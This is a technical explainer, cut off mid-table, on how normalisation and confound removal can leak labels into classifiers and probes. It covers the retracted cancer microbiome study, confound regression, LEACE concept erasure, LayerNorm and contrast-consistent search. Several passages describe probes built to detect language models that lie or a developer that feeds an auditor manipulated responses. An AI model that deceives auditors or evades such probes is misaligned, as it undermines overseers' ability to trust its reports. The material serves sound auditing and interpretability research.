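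Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reported two errors, one of them in the raw counts. The initial filter had missed many human reads, and some bacterial genomes in the reference database contained stretches of human DNA, so the pipeline counted human reads as bacterial. For 156 bladder samples, the original data averaged 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, and the re-analysis found 36.

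The other error was a preprocessing leak. In the raw data, 17,624 samples had no reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses, and one sample had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 other samples in the archive had a value that low or lower. A threshold at that value would detect 90% of these tumours and wrongly flag 0.4% of the other samples. Because the cancer is rare, about half of all flagged samples would still be something else. In one of the original classifiers for this cancer, *Hepandensovirus* had more weight than any other genus.

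*Mulikevirus* shows the same pattern. All 906 samples from patients with head and neck cancer had zero reads. After normalisation, 38 of the 70 normal tissue samples had the value 3.07584214 and another 18 had 3.07585718. The vast majority of the 693 tumour samples had larger values.

To measure the overall effect, Gihawi and colleagues extracted a part of the raw data, covering 16,567 samples and 170 genera, in which every value was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values, which were available for 66 of the genera in the dataset they used, and kept the 12,803 primary tumours. They then ran the original authors' code to train one classifier for each of 32 cancer types. The median sensitivity was 0.94 and the median specificity was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, the classifier did at least as well as the published one.

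A table of zeros contains no information about cancer type, so everything these classifiers learned must have come from other inputs to the normalisation. Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the procedure went wrong. The repeated values suggest that it adjusted the data by group, because two samples with the same raw count and the same group memberships would get the same output. Sequencing depth may also have contributed. In its standard form, voom adds one half to each count and divides by roughly the sample's total, so a zero in a deeply sequenced sample becomes a lower value than a zero in a shallow one.

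### Which variable the normalisation received

Gihawi and colleagues concluded that the normalisation had attached information about tumour type to the data, possibly during its supervised step. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues objected, pointing out that, according to the methods section of their 2020 paper, the procedure never received the cancer type. Its biological variable was the sample type, with values such as primary tumour, normal tissue and normal blood. An independent re-analysis, *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), includes a correction on this point and credits it to Sepich-Poore.

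For classifiers that separated tumours from normal tissue, as in the *Mulikevirus* example, the sample type is the target itself, so the normalisation did receive the label. For classifiers that separated one cancer from the others, the label could get in only indirectly, through variables related to cancer type. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* found that sample type was strongly associated with several hospitals and with the sequencing method. It suggests, without claiming to have demonstrated it, that the procedure might exaggerate differences between tumour and normal samples, and that these exaggerated differences, together with microbes specific to each body site, could produce a signal for particular cancers.

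It does include a simulation of the general mechanism. The simulated data had 200 samples in four batches of 50, with up to 500 species and no disease effect. When the author assigned two fake conditions at random and passed them to SNM as the variable of interest, the normalised data showed no obvious false signal. The author then tied the conditions to the batches. As coded, each sample in two of the batches had a five-in-six chance of condition b, and no sample in the other two batches had it. After normalisation, the samples clustered by the fake condition and no longer by batch.

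Ordinary least squares shows in simplified form how this happens. For each species, the procedure estimates a condition effect and a batch effect together, then subtracts only the batch effect. The remaining data differ between the conditions by exactly the estimated condition effect. The true effect is zero, so this estimate is pure error, and the error is larger when condition and batch are correlated. With noise of standard deviation 1, the estimate's standard deviation per species is 0.14 if the conditions are spread evenly over the batches and 0.27 in the correlated design. Over 500 independent species, the distance between the condition means is about 3.2 noise standard deviations in the even design and 6.0 in the correlated one. Any two random halves of such data would also be about 3.2 apart, so subtracting the batch effect adds no separation in the even design.

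Sepich-Poore and colleagues also defended their original results with new analyses. They trained classifiers separately on the data from each of seven sequencing centres, once with raw counts and once with normalised values. The AUROCs were equivalent, and the two sets of classifiers relied on significantly similar genera. They got similar results with ConQuR, a correction method designed for microbiome data, and with only the 184 genera that an independent study had found in tumours. They estimated that only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human sequences.

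These comparisons are evidence that cancer types can be told apart within one centre without the normalisation, but they do not explain how genera with no reads came to separate cancers in the normalised data. *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* notes that samples sequenced at one centre still came from different hospitals and body sites, which could also produce the within-centre signal. Sepich-Poore and colleagues also scrambled the labels as a control and found that performance fell equally for raw and corrected data. But if the labels are scrambled after normalisation, this also breaks the link between any artificial tags and the labels, so leaky data would pass the test too.

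*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024. By then, more than a dozen other studies had built on its data. Several had downloaded the normalised values. Even a careful split of those values into training and held-out data could not have prevented the leak, because the tags were already in every sample.

### Regressing out a confound

Researchers in medicine and neuroscience often remove a confound by regression. For each feature j, they fit a line that predicts the feature from the confound c, and they replace the feature with its residual:

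residual = x_j − (a_j + b_j c).

When the confound has only two values, the fitted line passes through the two group means, so regressing out the confound is the same as centring by group. If the confound is also the target, regressing it out is class-wise centring.

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *CONFOUND-LEAKAGE*, deliberately used the target itself as the confound to show the worst the procedure can do, since no other confound can be more closely related to the target. They fitted the regressions on the training data only and applied them unchanged to the test data, but each test example's residual still depended on its own label.

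Their first demonstration used data on bank customers to predict who would subscribe to a term deposit. A decision tree with at most two levels of questions reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the original features and 0.98 after the regression. The regression hardly changed the features, with a median correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions.

Shuffling every feature before the regression removed the features' relation to the target. The tree's AUROC was 0.52 on the shuffled features and 0.98 after the regression. Across ten public datasets, regressing out the target in this way improved decision trees on eight, random forests and multilayer perceptrons (small neural networks) on seven, and support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel on five. Logistic and linear regression performed worse.

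### Why a tree can use the residuals and a linear probe mostly cannot

A feature with only two values shows how the label gets in. Suppose the feature equals 1 for 40% of group A and 41% of group B, and 0 otherwise. It is almost useless for telling the groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.505. Centring by group subtracts 0.40 from everyone in A and 0.41 from everyone in B, which leaves four possible values:

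| Original value | Residual in group A | Residual in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The residual now identifies the group of every example. A decision tree needs three thresholds to separate the groups, at about −0.405, 0.1 and 0.595. Trees use only the order of the values, so a gap of 0.01 works as well as a gap of 10. A multilayer perceptron can also learn the pattern by combining several steep steps into a function that rises and falls.

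As the feature increases, a linear probe's score can only rise or only fall, but the groups alternate B, A, B, A, so the probe can't separate them. The residuals also average zero in both groups, so by the same argument as for class-wise centring, a probe that minimises the log loss on these examples gives the feature no weight.

But the protection is incomplete, because AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If rounding or an unfinished optimisation leaves a tiny positive weight on this feature, the probe ranks a random member of A above a random member of B with probability 0.60 × 0.59 + 0.40 = 0.754. A tiny negative weight gives 0.246. If a probe has near-zero weights but an AUROC far from 0.5, a researcher should be suspicious. A linear probe can also detect the group directly if the means come from a separate reference set, as in the 9-standard-deviation example.

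Hamdan and colleagues showed that a slight imbalance between the classes can produce the effect. A simulated binary feature that was perfectly balanced between the classes gave an AUROC of 0.5 after the regression, because both classes had the same mean. When they swapped two values of the feature within each fold, the AUROC rose to 1.0. They also trained a decision tree on two binary features from heart disease data. Before the regression, the tree had 117 nodes and an AUROC of 0.74. Afterwards, it had five nodes and an AUROC of 0.99.

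Rounded numbers have the same weakness. In another simulation, a continuous random feature had no value for predicting a random target, either before or after the regression. When the feature was rounded to one digit, the share of variance that the model explained on test data (R²) rose from −0.08 to 0.70. (A negative R² means that the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.)

Hidden states can also leak the label this way, though less easily than binary features. Sparse autoencoder features are zero for most inputs, so centring them by group turns those zeros into minus the group's mean, much like the zero counts of *Hepandensovirus*. Language models also often compute in bfloat16, a number format whose neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If a researcher subtracts group means at higher precision, each group's residuals fall on a grid with its own offset. A flexible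 probe could in principle detect the offset, although averaging over tokens would blur it, and it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

Continuous features can also leak through the shape of their distribution. Hamdan and colleagues added a few extreme values to a standard normal feature, on opposite sides for the two classes. These values pulled the class means apart, so subtracting each class's mean shifted the ordinary values of the two classes in opposite directions. The AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.58, and by a similar amount on test data without the extreme values.

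### A leak or a signal that the confound had hidden?

Regressing out a confound can raise a probe's score without leaking the label. Suppose a feature is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus unit-variance noise and a topic-dependent offset of +10 or −10. If topic and truth are unrelated, a logistic probe on this feature scores about 50%, because the offset is much larger than the difference between true and false statements. Regressing out topic subtracts each topic's mean and raises the score to 84%, because it makes the truth information already in the feature easier to use.

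Hamdan and colleagues call this possibility "information-reveal" and use two tests to tell it from a leak, one of which is the shuffling test described above. Shuffled features have no signal to reveal, so a score above chance after the regression must come from the regression. But such a score only shows that a leak is possible, not that it explains the result on the real features.

The second test therefore keeps the real features but trains the model on the fitted values a_j + b_j c, which the regression would remove. Hamdan and colleagues argue that if the regression works by removing noise, the fitted values should predict the target no better than the original features do. On the bank data, the model trained on the fitted values had an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.75 for the original features.

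This second test is weaker than it looks. With a single confound, every fitted value is a linear function of that confound, so the test only measures whether the confound predicts the target better than the features do. When the confound is the target, the score must be 1.0 unless every slope is zero. With other confounds, a high score shows that the confound contains information about the target that could leak, but a model trained on the residuals may not use it.

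The shuffling test can also miss a leak. In one simulation, a feature was related to the target only through a binary confound, so removing the confound successfully should have left nothing to predict. But R² rose from 0.29 before removal to 0.42 after it. With shuffled features, R² stayed at about zero, because the leak came from a difference in the shape of the feature's distribution between the two groups, and shuffling destroyed that difference. The test on the removed part did indicate a leak, with an R² of 0.51. Hamdan and colleagues say they know of no procedure that can definitively rule out a leak.

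Their clinical example is the most realistic. The data contained 6,016 features of recorded speech from 126 people, some with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and some without. A random forest distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC to 0.86. Regressing out only the depression score raised it to 0.91. Shuffled speech features gave an AUROC of 0.84 after the same regression, and so did the part that the regression removed.

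Depression scores correlated strongly with the diagnosis in this sample (0.61). The shuffled result shows that a forest can recover enough of the depression score from the residuals to reach 0.84 without using anything about speech. It is harder to say how much of the 0.91 comes from speech. Unlike class-wise centring, this pipeline can run on a new patient, because a clinician can measure depression without knowing the diagnosis. But the classifier may rely heavily on the variable the researchers meant to exclude.

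When Hamdan and colleagues simulated weaker confounds, whose correlation with the target ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, random forests showed a possible leak on five of the ten public datasets. The removed part beat the original features on only three. So the near-perfect scores occur in the extreme case, and the risk of leakage from an ordinary confound depends on its relation to the target and on the kind of features.

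### Centring by template, dataset, speaker or model

In probing, the groups are usually sources of examples. A researcher may centre by template because sentence frames shift the hidden states, by dataset because one contains longer texts than another, or by speaker when probing a speech model. Normalising the two halves of contrast pairs separately is also group normalisation.

The first thing to check is how the label is distributed over the groups. If all the honest replies come from one dataset and all the deceptive ones from another, centring by dataset is the same as centring by class. If every group has the same share of each label, tagging examples with their group does not help to predict the label.

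Centring by group can also hide a real signal. Suppose that true and false statements differ by a fixed amount along some direction, and that two equally large datasets have shares p and 1 − p of true statements. The mean of a mostly true dataset is shifted towards "true", so subtracting it removes part of the signal. Across both datasets, the average difference between true and false statements shrinks to 4p(1 − p) of its original size, which is 36% when p = 0.9 and zero when p = 1. The difference also disappears if the target is a speaker's diagnosis and the researcher centres by speaker, because each speaker has only one label.

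Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, normalise by model. One of their experiments simulates a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The probe receives the query and the reported response, which includes hidden activations at higher levels of access, and has to decide whether the response came from that query. The audited models are 1,500 small classifiers whose activations differ in scale, which a probe could use to recognise individual models. To prevent this, Goyal and colleagues z-score each model's hidden activations separately, with means and standard deviations from all of its examples, honest and manipulated.

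Normalising by model does not appear to leak the label. The statistics do not use the labels, and every query contributes one honest and one manipulated response, so exactly half of each model's responses are honest. Knowing which model an example came from therefore does not help predict its label. Each model also belongs entirely to the training, validation or test set, so its statistics do not carry information from one set to another.

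The normalisation may still affect what we can conclude about access from the experiment. On average, AUROC rose by 0.08 when the probe was given the logit (the model's raw output score) and by a further 0.06 when it was also given the last hidden layer. But the experiment z-scored only the hidden activations by model, so they show how a response compares with the same model's other responses, which a raw logit doesn't. Some of the 0.06 could come from that comparison rather than the hidden layer itself. Z-scoring the logit in the same way would test this. An auditor who could send only a few queries would also struggle to estimate each model's means and standard deviations.

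The balance between honest and manipulated examples could matter more in other settings. Suppose that lying shifts a model's states by two standard deviations along some direction, and that an auditor trains a linear probe on models that lie in half of their replies, after subtracting each model's mean from its states. Honest replies then average −1 and lies +1, and a threshold at zero flags 16% of honest replies. If the auditor applies the same centring and probe to a model that lies in 2% of its replies, honest replies average −0.04, and the probe flags 48% of them. A researcher who reports only AUROC would miss this problem, because subtracting one vector from all of that model's states shifts every probe score by the same amount and leaves its AUROC unchanged.

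Goyal and colleagues also measured the effect of normalising by dataset. They trained small neural probes to detect lies that language models were instructed to tell, then tested them on other kinds of lies. For their main results, they scaled the new data with the training data's means and standard deviations, which an auditor would have in practice. For comparison, they rescaled each new dataset with its own statistics. On one set of lies, in which models misdescribed themselves, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.014 at any level of access. On the other three sets, the averages differed by up to 0.03 or 0.04, and the largest difference for a single language model was 0.11. The average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the training type of lie to 0.67 on new types, so the choice of scaling accounts for little of that drop.

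## Can a probe recover a quantity that was removed or normalised away?

A probe can often recover a quantity that was removed or normalised away. For example, dividing a vector by its length may fail to remove the intended quantity, and can even make that quantity easier for a linear probe to read.

### Deleting a coordinate after normalising

Suppose a researcher describes each statement by five sparse autoencoder features. For one statement their values are 2, 5, 6, 3 and 4. The researcher divides by the sum, which gives shares of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.20, and then deletes the fifth share because it might give away the label. The other four add up to 0.80, so the fifth must have been 0.20. In general,

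z₅ = 1 − (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄).

Because the right-hand side is linear, a linear probe can do as well without the fifth share as with it by adjusting its constant and its other four weights. A probe without a constant can do the same if the researcher centres the shares, because centred shares add up to zero.

If the researcher deletes the fifth feature first and divides afterwards, the remaining values 2, 5, 6 and 3 become 0.125, 0.3125, 0.375 and 0.1875. These shares are the same whatever the fifth value was, so this route is closed. (The fifth feature may still correlate with the other four in the network's own states, but then the probe is using something that the network computed.)

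A probe also has to learn the relation from its training data, which is easy with five shares. With 4,096 otherwise independent coordinates, the probe would have to give 4,095 of them almost the same weight, and 160 training statements are far too few to learn that.

Scaling to unit length creates a similar constraint on the squares. The vector (6, 4, 4, 4, 4) has length 10, so scaling turns it into (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). If the researcher then drops the 0.6, the remaining vector has length 0.8, and the size of the missing coordinate is

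|z₁| = √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6.

The remaining length does not reveal the sign of the removed coordinate. If the first coordinate were +6 for true statements and −6 for false ones, the remaining length would be 0.8 in both cases and would not help a probe separate them. If the scaled coordinate were 0.6 for true statements and 0.1 for false ones, the remaining lengths would be 0.8 and 0.995, and a probe that can square its inputs could separate the classes.

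A linear probe cannot compute a length, but it may be able to use the fact that a larger first coordinate makes all the others smaller after normalisation. It could in this example, because the other coordinates are all positive and would be about 0.40 for true statements and 0.50 for false ones. If they varied symmetrically around zero, their averages would be zero in both classes and a linear probe could not use them to tell the classes apart. Deleting the first coordinate before normalising prevents the leak here too, because (4, 4, 4, 4) always scales to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

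### How dividing by length can expose length

Researchers often scale states to unit length so that the probe cannot use length. But if one coordinate equals 10 in every state, dividing by length turns it into 0.25 in a state of length 40 and 0.20 in a state of length 50. The coordinate was useless to the probe before the division, but afterwards it is inversely proportional to the state's original length.

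A coordinate that is only nearly constant can still carry information about the original length after normalisation. Suppose that state lengths vary by 8% within each class and that true statements have states 8% longer on average than false ones. A classifier that measured length directly would be right about 69% of the time. If the coordinate varies by 5%, a classifier using only its normalised value would be right about 66% of the time.

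A shared direction can play the same role as a single coordinate. Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023), in *Learn or Recall?*, found that the last hidden states of the language model Pythia-410m occupy a narrow cone, so they share a large component. If such a component grows in proportion to the length of the vector, a linear probe can read length from the raw states, and dividing by length removes that information. If the component stays fixed while the rest of the vector varies, a probe can't read length from it until the states are divided by length. Centring before dividing prevents this second case, because it sets the fixed component to zero, and zero divided by any length is still zero.

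### What LayerNorm and RMSNorm discard

Language models also normalise their own states. Most use either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which rescale each vector with statistics of that vector alone. For the four-dimensional state (9, 1, 3, 3), LayerNorm does the following:

1. It subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which is 4, and gets (5, −3, −1, −1).
2. It divides by their standard deviation, which is 3, and gets about (1.67, −1, −0.33, −0.33).
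3. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. The gains and shifts are the same for every vector.

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes the first two steps geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, 1, 1), and dividing by the standard deviation scales the remainder to length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Here d is 4, so the length is 2.

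RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. It divides by the root mean square of the coordinates, which is 5, to get (1.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6). This vector also has length 2. RMSNorm then applies its learned gains.

LayerNorm therefore discards two numbers per vector, the mean and the standard deviation. The state (28, 12, 16, 16) is twice the original plus 10 in each coordinate and produces exactly the same output, so no later step can determine from that output which state produced it. RMSNorm discards only the overall scale. Gupta and colleagues contrast this with batch normalisation, which later weights can undo because it uses the same means and scales for every vector. Centring and scaling with statistics fitted on training data can be undone in the same way.

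| Quantity | In the raw state | After RMSNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the coordinates | A linear probe can read it | A linear probe can read it relative to the root mean square | Removed |
| Length | Needs a nonlinear probe, unless the states share a direction | Removed, unless a nearly constant coordinate exposes it | Removed, unless a nearly constant coordinate exposes it |
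| A coordinate deleted afterwards | No constraint reveals it | A nonlinear probe can recover its size but not its sign | A linear probe can recover it, sign included |

The last entry follows from step 1, which makes the coordinates add up to zero. Learned gains and shifts do not prevent recovery as long as no gain is zero, because a linear probe can compensate for them.

It matters whether a researcher takes states before or after a normalisation layer. Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm. The lengths of the hidden vectors grew from layer to layer and varied widely, and normalisation cut the standard deviation of those lengths by a factor of 10 to 100. In both kinds of model, the vectors had on average almost no component along the all-ones direction, which is the component LayerNorm removes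 by subtracting the mean, so Gupta and colleagues called that step redundant. The mean could still vary with a particular target even if it is small on average, and a probing study would have to check that for its own labels.

### Comparing raw, unit-length and length-only probes

To test directly whether a state's length carries information about the target, one can train one probe on the raw states, one on the same states scaled to unit length, and one on the length alone. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, did this for seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The targets came from four datasets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment (two datasets).

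Scaling the states to unit length changed the linear probe's accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the sentiment dataset SST-2, accuracy was 92.5% on raw states and 92.4% on scaled ones. Accuracy from length alone ranged from 45% to 58% and averaged 52%. On the truthfulness data, it was above 50% for all seven models and averaged 54%, so length may carry a little information about the answer there.

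So length cannot explain much of the raw probes' success on these concepts. The length-only result matters as much as the unit-length one, because a probe on states scaled to unit length could still recover length from a coordinate that was nearly constant before scaling. The length-only test would miss a class that contains both unusually short and unusually long states, because a linear probe on one number can only apply a threshold.

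The result may not hold for targets related to a token's position. In six of the seven models, the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token was 6 to 9% of the mean (53% in Gemma-2-9B). Over all prompt tokens it was 100 to 479%, partly because the first token has an unusually large norm in the Llama and Qwen models. A probe given tokens from many positions could use the norm to identify the first one. If the researcher averages tokens, the norm of the average also depends on the number of tokens and how similar their vectors' directions are.

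A state's length can also affect the network's predictions without encoding the concept. When Aparin and Gaintseva pushed states strongly towards a concept, making the states 20% longer cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. The extra length hardly changed the push's effect on the concept.

Zheng and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. When they classified users' requests, cosine-similarity probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, and they attribute this to the loss of differences in feature length. But a cosine probe also normalises each class's weight vector, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the states' length. Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison isolates it better because it doesn't constrain the probe's weights.

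A study of vision models gives a more mixed picture. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, used 256 fixed random directions instead of trained probes. They measured how strongly the projections of a network's features related to the difficulty of each example, defined as the fully trained network's error on it. They compared four versions of the features:

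- **Raw:** the features as they are.
- **Unit:** the features scaled to unit length.
- **Orthogonalised:** the features without the directions that the network's output layer reads.
- **Strict:** both changes together.

As the network learned to estimate surface orientation in photographs, linear alignment with difficulty rose by 0.0073 for raw features and by 0.0093 for orthogonalised ones. It fell by 0.0009 for unit-length features and by 0.0008 for the strict version, which combines both changes. Scaling alone is therefore enough to remove the gain, although Chandrasekhar and Melnyk attribute its absence in the strict version to the combination. The raw gain is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.0053 across five training runs.

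Other measures on the same task barely depended on length. The held-out R² of a flexible predictor based on a single projection rose by 0.036 with raw features and 0.038 with unit-length ones. For a network that filled in missing parts of images, scaling made almost no difference to any measure. These results involve random directions, small effects and an unusual target, so we can infer little from them about trained probes for truth or sentiment. But they show that the effect of removing length can depend on both the task and the measure.

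### What linear concept erasure guarantees

A researcher may want to remove a whole concept, such as gender or topic, wherever the states encode it, rather than just length or a named coordinate. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this for linear probes. The paper *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear probe can beat the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean state. Class-wise centring creates this condition on its training data.

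LEACE meets the condition without using the label of the example it transforms. It estimates how the state's coordinates vary together and how each varies with the concept. It then uses these estimates to compute one fixed map that removes the covariance with the concept while changing the states as little as possible on average. For a concept with two values, the map removes a single direction.

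A two-dimensional example shows what "as little as possible" means. Suppose the first coordinate is y + n and the second is n, where y is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is noise with variance 1. Deleting the first coordinate would remove y and leave (0, n). LEACE uses the second coordinate to estimate the noise in the first, subtracts only y, and leaves (n, n).

He, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee applies to the data used to fit the map. If the fitting set is small, it can offer almost no protection on new data. Suppose the mean states of true and false statements are 3 standard deviations apart in a 4,096-dimensional space with independent noise. An ideal linear probe is then right 93% of the time. With 100 fitting statements per class, the sampling error in the difference between the class means is about 9 standard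 deviations long, three times the real difference. LEACE therefore removes a direction that is mostly noise, and an ideal linear probe still gets 92% of new statements right. This falls to 85% with 1,000 fitting statements per class and to 67% with 10,000.

After LEACE, a linear probe trained to its optimum on the data used to fit LEACE has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data, no matter how much of the concept remains in new data. If the researcher fits LEACE on all 200 statements before splitting them, the held-out score can fall far below chance, for the same reason as with class-wise centring.

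Other linear scores can have an AUROC far from 0.5 even when both classes have the same mean, as in the example of a two-valued feature centred by group. LEACE guarantees that no linear predictor beats a constant one on a convex loss such as log loss, but this guarantee doesn't cover ranking, which is what AUROC measures.

### Erasing a concept that is related to the target

A concept can also remain readable within subgroups. He et al. study chest X-rays that a hospital might share for diagnosing a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient has a chest tube. Patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a tube. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have the diagnosis, compared with 30% of patients without one, and that the diagnosis raises one coordinate by 2 units among patients with the same tube status. The difference in diagnosis rates alone makes the average for patients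 with a tube (0.8 − 0.3) × 2 = 1 unit higher than the average for patients without one.

LEACE makes the two overall averages equal, so if the 2-unit effect of the diagnosis survives, patients with a tube must score 1 unit lower than other patients with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that difference to predict the tube. He and colleagues prove that, in general, when target and attribute are related, erasing the attribute overall must either destroy the linear signal for the target or leave the attribute linearly readable among examples with the same target label.

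In the experiments, the attribute remained readable within target groups for all four vision models on 85 pairs of celebrity-photograph attributes. The gap between the overall test and the within-group test grew with the strength of the association between attribute and target. On the chest X-rays, a test that ignored the diagnosis was worse at finding tubes than the diagnosis alone would have been, yet tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A researcher who erases topic from a truth probe's input should therefore also test whether topic is readable among the true statements and among the false ones.

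### Recovery through a classifier with several classes

A second model trained on the erased states may recover the concept even when linear erasure works perfectly. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) prove in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that a linear classifier's yes-or-no output cannot reveal the concept to another linear classifier if the models' probabilities take only two values. With more than two classes, this protection can fail completely.

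Their counterexample has the same structure as the truth probe with separate coordinates for match and negation. Each quadrant of a plane contains one cluster of states, and opposite quadrants share the same concept value. No linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant, but a four-class linear classifier with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) can identify each state's quadrant. If a researcher records the predicted quadrant as four yes-or-no features, a linear probe on those features recovers the concept perfectly.

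The classifier's scores are linear in the state, but choosing the highest score is a nonlinear operation. A pipeline that replaces states with predicted categories, or with a multiclass classifier's probabilities, applies a nonlinear step after the erasure. The theorem only shows that a suitable classifier exists for data arranged in this way, and classifiers trained for an ordinary task may reveal much less.

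An experiment in *LEACE* indicates how large the problem is in practice. The researchers erased gender from the language model BERT's states for short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. It rose to 0.158 after they refitted the classifier on the erased states, although gender was no longer linearly readable overall. The gap is measured within each profession, so this could also be an instance of the within-group problem that He and colleagues describe.

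### Information that survived and information added later

When an erased concept becomes readable again after a later step, either it may have survived in a form the first probe couldn't read, or the later step may have brought it back from somewhere else.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports that a network recovered a numerical target after LEACE had removed it from the output of the first block. A newly trained linear probe on that output had an R² of about zero after the erasure, compared with 0.903 before. After the attention step of the next block, a linear probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. The study concludes that the erasure left behind information from which the network could rebuild a linear representation. *LEACE* deals with such recoveries by erasing the concept at every layer in turn, fitting each map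 on states that the earlier erasures have already changed.

The most reliable way to distinguish the two explanations is to trace the inputs of the later step. That step can add information only if it receives something besides the erased states, such as unerased states from another layer, the text itself or, as in confound regression, a value specific to the example. LEACE needs the concept's value only for fitting, so it adds no information when it is fitted on a separate set.

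Training a more flexible probe on the erased states can test whether the information survived. Success on held-out data shows that it did, but failure doesn't show that it was removed, because another kind of probe might still succeed. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), which aims to block nonlinear probes as well as linear ones, a four-layer neural network recovered the concept in one dataset with 52.9% accuracy, where always guessing the more common value would give 50.1%. A method that looks up the most similar training examples reached 57.3% on the same states. Nonlinear erasure also carries risks. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), all the methods that erased quadratic information showed some backfiring, whereas LEACE reliably made features harder to learn.

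## Can contrast pairs and difference vectors supply the answer?

A contrast pair does not reveal which of its two versions is true, but subtracting their states in the order "true minus false" uses the label. Subtracting the states of two separate inputs can also introduce a comparison that the network never made. Researchers centre the states to remove the effect of the word that distinguishes the two versions, but combinations of that word with other features of the text remain, and a probe may find one of those instead of truth.

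### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's representation of truth without using labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two is correct, so a probe p that reads truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. CCS trains a linear probe to minimise the average over all questions of

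[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term, the consistency loss, penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would have a consistency loss of zero, so the second term, the confidence loss, adds a penalty of 0.25 for such a probe. After training, the method outputs "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5.

On the raw states, a probe can get almost zero loss by giving every text that ends in "Yes" a probability near 1 and every text that ends in "No" a probability near 0. It would then answer "Yes" to every question. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean state of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's state, and the mean state of the "No" texts from each "No" text's state. They also rescale the features, but say this isn't essential.

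This is a form of group normalisation. It uses the word the researcher appended, which is known for any new question, whereas class-wise centring needs the correct answer. Because Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, knowing the group does not help to predict truth. If 90% of the answers were "Yes", the subtraction would shrink the average difference between true and false texts to 36% of its original size, as in the earlier example of centring by dataset. Balancing the answers requires labels, so labels do help the method a little.

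They also enter when the researchers score the probe. The loss does not determine which of the probe's two outputs means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues compute the accuracy both ways on the test set and report the higher one. For a probe that guesses, this raises the expected accuracy from 50% to about 52% with 400 test questions, or 56% with 40. It also turns a score far below chance into one equally far above it. (Their appendix describes a way to settle the question without labels, using statements joined by "and".)

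CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2% over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly gave 67.2% after correcting for their bias towards particular answers, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. The scoring rule cannot account for an accuracy of 71.2%, so the probes found directions related to the correct answers. It is less clear why they found those directions and not others.

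### What centring leaves behind

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested this with film reviews. They made a contrast pair from each review by writing two prompts that contained it, one ending with a statement that its sentiment was "positive" and the other that it was "negative". They then appended "Banana" to both prompts in each pair for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest.

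Suppose w is +1 when the prompt's label word is "positive" and −1 when it is "negative", and d is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The product w × d is −1 exactly when w and d differ, so it represents their XOR. Suppose also that the network encodes w, d and w × d along three separate directions.

In the "positive" half of the data, w is always +1, so centring reduces it to zero. Half of those prompts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so d and w × d both have a mean of zero and centring doesn't change them. The same happens in the "negative" half.

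| Label word | Last word | w before centring | w after centring | d after centring | w × d after centring | Output of a probe that reads w × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
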